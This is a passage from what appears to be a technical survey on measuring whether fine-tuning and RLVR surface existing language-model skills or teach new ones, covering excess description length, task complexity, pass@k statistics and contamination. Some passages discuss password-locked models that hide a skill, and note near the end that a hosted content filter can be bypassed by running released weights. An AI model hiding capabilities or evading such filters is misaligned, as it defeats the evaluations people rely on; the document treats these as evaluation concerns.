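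| Label | Probability, checkpoint A | Bits | Probability, checkpoint B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.6 | | 5.4 |
| EDL (total minus 5 × 0.15) | | 1.8 | | 4.6 |

A benchmark run before and after training would give the same results for both checkpoints. The EDL shows that checkpoint A needed only one example to reach the result after training, which suggests it already had most of the skill.

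An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which researchers seldom know. EDL instead subtracts the loss that training reached, so researchers can compute EDL from ordinary training logs and a test set.

### Four toy cases

Donoway and colleagues use simple cases to show what EDL measures. If the labels are coin flips, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send 1,000 of them. However thoroughly the final model has memorised the old labels, it still needs one bit for each new one, so the EDL is zero. The EDL can be negative if memorising makes the model confidently wrong on new questions.

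This is useful as a control, but it also means that EDL misses isolated facts. A model that learns Deeb and Roger's invented birth years would have an EDL of about zero when tested on other people, because the years it has learned don't help it predict theirs. EDL can therefore help distinguish surfacing from teaching for a rule or a method, but not for a list of unrelated facts.

A yes-or-no label can carry more than one bit. Suppose a learner is considering eight equally likely rules, and seven of them give the answer "no" to a question while one gives "yes". The learner therefore assigns "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if "yes" is correct, the label carries 3 bits and eliminates seven rules. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain elicitation from very little data. A pretrained model may have several ways to respond to a prompt, and one example can show which one is wanted.

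However, they overstate the point when they write that a label with low entropy can provide log m bits about a choice among m rules. The mutual information between the label and the choice can't exceed the label's entropy. In the example, the answer would be "no" seven times out of eight, which eliminates only one rule, so the label provides 0.54 bits on average. It provides 3 bits only when the answer is "yes", either by luck or because someone who knows the right rule picked the question.

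Rare inputs have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves one bit on each question it applies to, but applies to only 2% of questions, lowers the average test loss by 0.02 bits. A model could learn to solve a few very hard problems with almost no change in its EDL, so a researcher interested in those problems would have to measure them separately.

Learning a format can distort the result in the other direction. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", those words may take many bits to encode in the first few examples and almost none afterwards. This early drop can hide how quickly the model is learning the maths. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

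### How elicitation and teaching differ as data grows

For a skill with many parts, the EDL per example should rise before it falls. Suppose a task has K separate concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and learning a concept saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

A few examples leave most concepts unknown, so the model still does badly on the test. As it covers more concepts, each example becomes more valuable, until most new examples repeat what the model already knows. The EDL per example peaks at n ≈ 1.79K. The table uses K = 100 and Δ = 1 bit, and compares this model with one that needs only one example and one bit to identify a skill it already has.

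| Examples | EDL per example, 100 concepts to learn | EDL per example, one example is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 179 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The companion study, *Bits That Count*, tested this difference on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Its models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion). As the dataset grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when a model already had the skill, but rose at first when the model had to learn it. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum score.

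The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew before EDL was measured on the target task. First teaching the model multiplication in ordinary operator notation cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned a curve typical of teaching into one typical of elicitation. The target task stayed the same, so the earlier training must have caused the change. As a further control, shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero.

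The study also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. LoRA fell behind once the EDL passed a limit that depended on the number of trained parameters. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore fall behind at about 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation, but only above a million bits for teaching. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that adapters can store a couple of bits per trained parameter, so the teaching limit is close to what an adapter can hold. The elicitation limit is far lower, and Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains it.

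### The same skill can have a different EDL

EDL depends on how the model is trained, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples and its loss falls linearly from 2 bits to 0.5 bits. If the fall takes 100 examples, the EDL is 75 bits. At a lower learning rate it might take all 1,000, and the EDL would be 750 bits. The starting checkpoint, the data and the final loss are the same in both runs, but the higher EDL makes the slower run look more like teaching.

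Batch size has a similar effect. Training usually updates the model after a batch of examples, and the definition measures the bits for every label in a batch with the model as it was before the update. Checkpoint A in the earlier example learned everything from one label and had an EDL of 1.8 bits. With batches of 64, the definition would count the starting number of bits 64 times, giving an EDL of about 118 bits. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only if the training procedure is fixed.

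The analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't settle the dispute over RLVR. Morris and colleagues give a rough count for reinforcement learning. A model's sampled answers contain no useful signal without their rewards, so k right-or-wrong rewards provide at most k bits per problem. Their GSM8K runs used four samples for each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. This is a limit on what the model could learn from the rewards, whereas EDL estimates what a model did learn.

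### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task by its inputs, its possible outputs and a rule for scoring them. The *task complexity* at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score(P) ≥ δ }

They define C(T_δ | θ) in the same way for programs that can use a model's weights θ at no cost. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

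I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would probably have to be very long, because it would need code for understanding English and planning solutions. With a language model available, a short program might be enough.

This leads to a formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a relatively short program that uses the pretrained model reaches a relatively high score. Each method of adapting a model can be written as a program, so the definition covers three kinds of evidence that people had cited separately.

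| Method | Contents of the program | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Adapter | Trained adapter weights | Adds them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Puts the prompt before each question |

The model compresses the examples and prompts, at −log₂ p bits per token. A data program is therefore about as long as Alice's whole message, plus a short script and the questions, which Bob already had. An adapter usually takes up 16 bits per parameter. If adapters hold only a couple of bits of information per parameter, as Tan and colleagues found, an adapter program could be several times longer than the information in it.

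### Results for SmolLM3 and Olmo3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each kind with SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were grade-school maths (GSM8K), English-to-French translation and instruction following (IFEval). Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Pretrained model | Task | Score reached | Program length in bits | Approximate size |
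|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 72.2% | 4,358 | 545 bytes |
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 78.4% | 1.2 million | 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 | 499 bytes |
| Olmo3 7B | Maths | 67.6% | 5 million | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | 68.5% | 25 million | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 58.4% | 50 billion | 6.2 gigabytes |

Without adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% on maths, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU on translation. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, those of medium length mostly contained training data, and the longest contained adapters or whole sets of weights. The script for a prompt program alone takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit maths program is a prompt program, its compressed prompt takes only about 650 bits. This is too few to teach a model arithmetic and English, so most of the information the model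 needs to reach 72.2% must come from the pretrained weights.

The SmolLM3 result is much weaker evidence. SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 50 billion bits. The program that reached 58.4% is therefore as long as a complete copy of a fine-tuned model, and a program of that length doesn't need the pretrained weights.

A much shorter program should reach the same score. It could contain the maths training set, which compresses to about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning to produce the same weights. The complexity would then be about 1/1,700 of the figure in the table.

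### Before and after post-training

The same methods show what each stage of training contributes. Olmo3 7B with random weights stayed near zero on maths however long the program was, so pretraining made high scores possible. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, hardly changed the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training greatly shortens the program needed for strong performance. This is a clear account of what "surfacing" a skill could mean.

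Post-training also raised the highest scores. SmolLM3's best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. The higher maths score does not contradict a ceiling, because a program of about 50 billion bits could contain the post-trained weights and score 82.8%. The programs they tried got the pretrained model no higher than 58.4% because of the training data and methods they used, not because of the length they allowed.

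The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, and SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens of selected text and long documents before post-training began. The post-training data for both models also included material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why those tasks needed so few bits after post-training.

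### The dispute with critics

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* is the main experimental challenge to the hypothesis. It reports results for base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, fine-tuned on growing numbers of examples. Performance followed a power law and kept rising up to the largest datasets. With Llama-3 8B, mistakes in style and format had mostly stopped decreasing after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

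They also found that preference votes, the kind of evidence that first supported the claim, can favour a model that has the right style but gets the answers wrong. The model they fine-tuned on the LIMA examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, against 46.5% for the one they fine-tuned on maths examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time.

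Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the formal hypothesis doesn't require performance to level off after a few examples. The target score is part of the definition, and some tasks may need a lot of information for the last few points. A steadily rising curve then only shows how complexity grows with the score. The results for Olmo3 32B are consistent with this. The model reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program and 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte one, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially.

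Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about two other arguments. Some researchers had called fine-tuning superficial because they could compress the change in weights to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that is still 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the compressed training data. Others had counted a skill as superficial only if retraining the output layer was enough to bring it out, and found that this didn't work for maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that retraining that layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure on maths is little evidence of what short programs can do.

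The reply reconciles the two sets of results by weakening the hypothesis. The 2023 version covered almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, while the formal version requires only that short programs exist for many tasks, so finding several tasks that need long programs wouldn't refute it. The formal version also describes what a little information can achieve without limiting what more information could add, so it isn't a ceiling claim.

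A short program can also supply the knowledge that a model lacks. The critics wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended, such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023?" A version fine-tuned for multi-step reasoning got 27% right, and 71% when the prompt included the relevant event. If each event compressed to about 100 bits, a program could carry all of them in little more than a kilobyte. The task would still count as superficial for this model, because the program is short and answering such questions from scratch is hard, even though the program supplied the missing facts.

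In principle, I(T_δ; θ) deals with this, because information that the program has to supply doesn't count towards the model's share. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't estimate C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program without a model, so they can't compute I(T_δ; θ).

### Only upper bounds

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Any program that works shows that the task's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few trained parameters, and failed. They say it is unclear whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was not good enough.

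To claim a ceiling on a skill, one has to show that no short program can bring the skill out, whereas a single short program that does so is enough to show that few bits are needed. For random facts, a counting argument can rule out short programs. The answers to 100 random questions with four options contain 200 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 190 bits, and each has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of getting every answer right, so the chance that any of them does is below one in a thousand. No similar argument is available for skills such as algebra, because nobody knows how far a method for solving problems can be compressed.

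Program length also depends on which code is counted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so a program can load a library without adding to its length. In theory, switching to another machine changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be the size of a large library, which is much larger than a program of 4,000 bits. They note that someone could abuse the rule by putting the whole solution in a library, and they say they didn't do so. The lengths are therefore comparable with each other, but the figure of "545 bytes" for a task depends on the libraries.

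### Cheap bits and expensive computation

A short program can take a very long time to run. Suppose a program samples answers from a model until a proof checker accepts one. It needs the same few lines of code whether p, the chance that a sample is accepted, is 0.3 or 10⁻⁴⁰. With no limit on running time, even an untrained model would find a proof eventually, so task complexity has the same weakness as the non-zero probability test. The experiments avoid this problem because their programs fine-tune or prompt a model in ordinary ways, but the definition doesn't require programs to work that way.

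*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption of unlimited computing power in the theory behind such measures. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm are easy to describe, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information. By the same reasoning, superhuman play has low task complexity even without a pretrained model, since a short program could run the whole training process.

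Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. EDL is calculated almost the same way, but uses the final test loss. A time limit would similarly repair the definition of task complexity by excluding programs that take too long to run.

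A program's length doesn't include the work of finding it either. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits, but finding them took a full reinforcement learning run. Similarly, learning that a one-in-a-million answer is correct provides about 20 bits, but finding one takes a million samples on average. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger model up to ten yes-or-no questions. This closed 23–72% of the performance gap between them on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The replies came to at most ten bits per answer, but producing them took the stronger model's knowledge and computation.

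### No natural cutoff

Neither measure gives a number of bits that separates surfacing existing capabilities from teaching new ones, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of scores against program lengths. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found a similarly smooth curve when it counted trained parameters.

The shape of the EDL curve comes closer to a natural dividing line, because it either rises at first or it doesn't. But researchers can miss the rise if their smallest dataset is too large. By the formula for separate concepts, the curve for a task with five new concepts peaks after about nine examples. A researcher who started with 50 examples would see only the decline and conclude that the model already had the skill. Many tasks also mix familiar and new parts. A model might know all the algebra in a set of problems but lack one technique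 that a tenth of them require, and its curve would combine a fall from the familiar parts with a small rise from the new one.

Donoway and colleagues leave open whether EDL measured early in training could predict the best performance a model will reach. If so, a researcher could fine-tune on a small dataset, predict a limit, and check the prediction with a much larger run.

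## How should a ceiling claim be stated so that it can fail?

Each definition of "already in the model" gives a different ceiling claim, so a result that refutes one claim may not refute another. The table shows the four checks applied to each definition and the result that would refute its claim.

| Test | Can a model fail it? | Does an untrained model fail it? | Can it run before fine-tuning? | Budget to state | Result that would refute the ceiling |
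|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero probability | No | No | Yes | None | None |
| Success for some k | No | No | Yes | None | None |
| Success within a fixed k | Yes | If answers are hard to guess | Yes | Attempts | The trained model solves problems that its checkpoint can't solve in k attempts |
| Cover@τ | Yes | If τ is above the guessing rate | Yes | τ | Training raises p past τ |
| CoT-pass@k | Yes | If the judge is sound | Yes | Attempts | Sound solutions appear where there were none |
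| Probability ratio | Yes | Yes | No | N | Training multiplies p by more than N |
| Prompting | Only if the prompt search is fixed | If the prompt doesn't supply the answer | Yes | Number and length of prompts | Training beats the best prompt found |
| Best-of-n | Yes | If the selector doesn't supply the answer | Yes | Attempts | Training beats the selected answers |
| Power sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sampler settings and tokens | Training beats the sampler |
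| Linear probe | Yes | If a random network's score is subtracted | Yes | Labelled examples and written tokens | Training succeeds where the probe found nothing |
| Small training run | Yes | If the same run fails from random weights | Yes, before a larger run | Examples, steps or parameters | A larger run produces a skill that the small one didn't |
| Excess description length | Yes | If a high final score is also required | Only on a small run | Bits | A larger run beats the limit predicted from the small one |
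| Program length | Only if the program search is fixed | If running time is limited | Yes | Bits and running time | Training reaches a score that no short program found had reached |

No result can refute the first two claims, while a Cover@τ claim with a high τ is too easy to refute. Excess description length needs its extra condition because a model that learns nothing from its examples scores about zero, just like a model that had nothing to learn. Li and Liu's accessible support has no row in the table because it becomes a test only when a researcher chooses one of these methods and sets its budget.

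### Where the verdicts differ

For the hypothetical checkpoint with four maths problems, the sampling tests give these chances of a pass:

| Test | p = 0.3 | p = 0.002 | p = 10⁻⁹ | p = 10⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero probability | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One success in a billion attempts | 100% | 100% | 63% | About 0 |
| One success in 1,000 attempts | 100% | 86% | About 0 | About 0 |
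| Five successes in 1,000 attempts | 100% | 5% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Success rate of at least 20% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tests in the table agree only on the easiest problem. Prompting, probing and training tests can't be added to it because p doesn't determine their results. A password-locked model might solve the hardest problem once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, then almost every time after a single demonstration. A model that had never learned the method could have the same p but need thousands of examples.

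### One claim in full

A claim that can fail needs every choice fixed before training starts. Here is one for RLVR:

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | 1,000 newly generated arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 steps, with whole-number answers of at least eight digits |
| Starting checkpoint | Olmo3 7B at the end of its first stage of pretraining, before mid-training |
| Training budget | Three RLVR runs on 10,000 other problems from the same generator, each of up to 1,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step |
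| Prompt and sampling | One fixed prompt with two worked examples, at temperature 1 with no truncation |
| Token limit | 8,192 per answer, in training and for both models in testing |
| k | 10,000 attempts |
| Success threshold | At least 30 correct answers in 1,000 attempts |
| Statistical test | Ten or more newly solved problems in any one run refute the claim |

> No RLVR run within this budget will make ten or more of the 1,000 test problems newly solvable.

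Each model makes 1,000 attempts at every problem, and a model that never succeeds on a problem makes 9,000 more attempts at that problem. A problem is newly solved if the starting checkpoint fails all 10,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least 30 times in its first 1,000. A problem is newly lost if it meets the same rule with the two models swapped.

A checkpoint with p = 0.001 on a problem has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. Even if all 1,000 problems had that p, we would expect only 0.05 of them to show no successes. A trained model with p = 0.01 has less than a one in a million chance of reaching 30 successes. On a newly solved problem, p therefore very likely rose at least tenfold, from below 0.001 to above 0.01. The claim requires ten such problems because a single one could result from a wrong answer key or a lucky shortcut.

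One surviving recipe would not prove the ceiling, since another recipe within the same budget might still refute it.

### Gains that come from sampling noise

A common shortcut is to give both models k attempts and count the problems that only the trained model solves. If training changed nothing, the chance that a problem would still look newly solved is

(1 − p)ᵏ · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

The first factor is the chance that the checkpoint fails every attempt, and the second is the chance that an identical model then succeeds at least once. Their product peaks at one quarter, when each model has an even chance of success. For 1,000 hypothetical problems and k = 1,000:

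| Problems | p | Chance of failing every attempt | Expected gains | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.01 or more | About 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 14% | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 61% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 90% | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Almost 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 44.2 | 44.2 |

Even without training, about 44 problems would look newly solved and about 44 newly lost. A paper that reported only the gains would seem to refute the ceiling. If a real training run gained 44 problems and lost 44, that would not be evidence of a change in coverage. If it gained 44 and lost only 10, chance would be a poor explanation, because 54 fair coin tosses give 44 or more heads only about twice in a million tries.

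Yang's results show why losses should be reported alongside gains. Trained models and the checkpoints they started from each had eight attempts at a set of physics problems. Across 5,400 pairings of a trained model with a problem, only the trained model succeeded in 392, and only its checkpoint succeeded in 457.

Ten newly solved problems under the model claim's stricter rule refute the claim, however many others the run loses, because losses don't cancel real gains. The stricter rule also excludes most problems that the checkpoint could already solve occasionally. Suppose training raises the hundred problems at p = 0.0005 to p = 0.05. The simple count would treat about 61 of them as new. The stricter rule would count fewer than one on average, because the checkpoint would almost always solve each problem at least once in 10,000 attempts.

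### Failing the test problems but not the training problems

A model's failure on test problems doesn't show that it will produce nothing to reward during a training run. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each problem.

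Qu then trained all three models with the same reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models still solved nothing, but Gemma-3-1B reached an average success rate of 48% on single attempts. The difference arose because Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before that training. Anyone testing a ceiling should therefore also sample the checkpoint on the training problems and record the results before training.

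The same experiment shows how testing steps separately can mislead. Some checkpoints had practised the first operation by itself but had seen the second only within 300 combined examples. They scored about zero when asked for the second operation alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised their success rates to between 17% and 40%. The models are small and the task is artificial, and Qu acknowledges that the results don't yet show that testing the steps improves on predictions made by sampling whole solutions.

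Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but never pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on harder problems by up to 42%.

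This result refutes a ceiling at k = 128 for these models, and hidden reasoning data in pretraining cannot explain it. It also suggests that studies disagree because a benchmark that pretraining already covers well leaves little room for pass@k to rise.

### Base models that have already studied reasoning

Most RLVR experiments use Qwen models, and recent "base" models have often had training that looks like post-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3's pretraining began with more than 30 trillion tokens of general text. A "reasoning stage" of about 5 trillion tokens followed, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data.

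Other developers go further. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pretraining data that include 4.3 million question-and-answer demonstrations (about 32 billion tokens) written by a Qwen model already trained to reason. The data also include datasets in the style of supervised fine-tuning. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports mixing fine-tuning data and written chains of thought into pretraining.

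This makes the word "pretraining" in a ceiling claim ambiguous. As with Olmo's synthetic reasoning traces, a skill learned from the same solutions raises the ceiling if the developer used them during pretraining, but counts as evidence against the ceiling if the developer used them later.

Mid-training also affects whether reinforcement learning works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a study called OctoThinker, in which the same GRPO recipe greatly improved Qwen but failed on Llama. It attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy data in Qwen's mid-training. Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence. With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems.

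A result from Qwen is therefore evidence about Qwen's whole recipe up to that checkpoint. To test pretraining on ordinary web text, a researcher needs a checkpoint from before training on reasoning data, so the model claim uses an early version of Olmo3.

### Benchmarks in the training data

Some Qwen models have also seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models completed the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of exact completions.

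| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question, which is hard to explain by reasoning.

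Contamination can distort a ceiling test in two ways. A memorised answer may appear among a base model's thousand samples and look like a rare success at reasoning. Training may also make memorised answers easier to retrieve, which looks like a gain in skill. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, though much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the chat format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

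Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3.1-8B or a 7B version of OLMo 2. In a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with misleading rewards, they could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated problems by scaling the activity of particular neurons. This is good evidence that retrieval caused those gains.

These findings weaken the evidence for a ceiling most where it comes from Qwen2.5 results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The leakage test found almost no exact completions on Minerva, so memorised test problems probably don't explain the lead that Yue and colleagues' 32B base model had there at k = 128. However, the test covered only smaller models, and a low completion rate can't rule out that a model saw a reworded problem.

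### Unequal limits and selected problems

A tight token limit often favours the trained model, but it can favour the starting checkpoint when training lengthens answers. Yang found that, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its answers, while its RLVR-trained version, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, finished 65%. Yang recommends comparing the models at the limit used in training or a higher one.

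The choice of test problems can also decide the result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that losses can't appear on *MATH-Beyond*, because they test each model only on problems that its starting checkpoint had failed. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, the checkpoint fails about 265 after a thousand attempts at each. A second run of the same checkpoint would solve about 44 of those, which would look like a 17% expansion.

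Filtering in the other direction hides expansion. Yang's main physics set contains only problems that an 8B model could sometimes solve, which limits how many newly solvable problems any training could add. Yang therefore repeated the comparison on 671 unfiltered problems. The safest procedure is to choose problems without using either model's answers, or at least to discard the answers used for selection and sample both models again.

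### Trying and succeeding

The statistical tests count correct answers regardless of what the model was doing when it gave them. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add if addition explains its output better than any other task does, so they don't assume that models have intentions.

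They suggest a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question says "the sum of" instead of using a plus sign. A model that had been told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check. To evaluate a capability, a researcher then:

1. writes many questions that call for the skill;
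2. runs the model under several *background conditions*, such as different prompts and sampling settings;
3. discards outputs that a test fixed in advance doesn't count as attempts;
4. checks whether any condition gives reliable success on the attempts that remain.

This adds a distinction that p leaves out:

p = P(attempt) × P(correct, given an attempt)

This formula assumes that only an attempt can produce a correct answer. Suppose a base model responds to a maths problem with more exam questions 90% of the time and attempts the problem the other 10%, getting half of those attempts right. Its p is 5%. If training makes it attempt every problem with no change in accuracy, p rises to 50%. Pass@1 has grown tenfold, but by Harding and Sharadin's definition the model already had the capability. If training had instead raised accuracy on attempts from 1% to 50%, their definition would support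 the claim that training taught the skill, provided the model had not already shown it under some other condition.

The account also explains why memorised answers shouldn't count. If a researcher changes the numbers in a MATH-500 problem and the model still gives the original answer, it probably recalled that answer rather than calculating it.

The definition doesn't supply a ceiling by itself. It allows any background conditions, so a critic can always suggest another prompt, and it doesn't set a success rate for "reliably". A model with p = 0.002 would usually lack the capability on this account, even if it passes at k = 1,000. The third step also lets a researcher make any model look capable by dismissing every failure as a non-attempt. A testable version would fix the conditions, the test for attempts and the success rate in advance.

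### Matching the budget to the decision

No single sampling budget k suits everyone who asks what a model can do. A user who gets one answer and can't check it needs a high per-sample success rate p. If p is 0.3, the answer is wrong seven times in ten, so a rise to 0.9 matters a great deal even though it barely changes pass@1,000. This user can learn almost nothing about the value of post-training from a ceiling measured at large k.

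A developer with a verifier can afford more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and a correct solution is worth $10. A success costs one cent divided by p on average, so sampling is worth the money if p is above 0.001. Solving the problem with p = 0.002 would cost about $5, and solving the one with p = 10⁻⁹ would cost about $10 million. The developer should set k from these costs and compare the cost of further sampling with the price of a training run.

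A body judging whether to release a model's weights needs a much larger sampling budget, because it can't withdraw them afterwards. If 1,000 groups each draw ten million answers over several years, they make 10¹⁰ attempts in total. They would almost certainly solve the one-in-a-billion problem, and one success would be enough to share the solution or train on it. They can also use distillation, partial credit and data that the original developer never had. A ceiling on RLVR at k = 1,000 is therefore very weak evidence about what these groups could achieve.

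For this decision, the methods slot should cover every kind of post-training that others could plausibly use, and the budget should reflect their combined resources for as long as the weights circulate. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent skill, while a skill that has to be taught has a higher and more predictable information barrier. Sampling can't distinguish a hidden skill from an absent one, so the evaluator has to make a serious attempt to fine-tune the model. Even then, a failed attempt is evidence only that the skill is out of reach within the budget spent, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

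Harding and Sharadin's distinction between a general capability and one specific to a deployment applies here too. A perfect content filter would remove a harmful capability from a hosted service but not from the underlying model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, so the evaluator should test the model without it.
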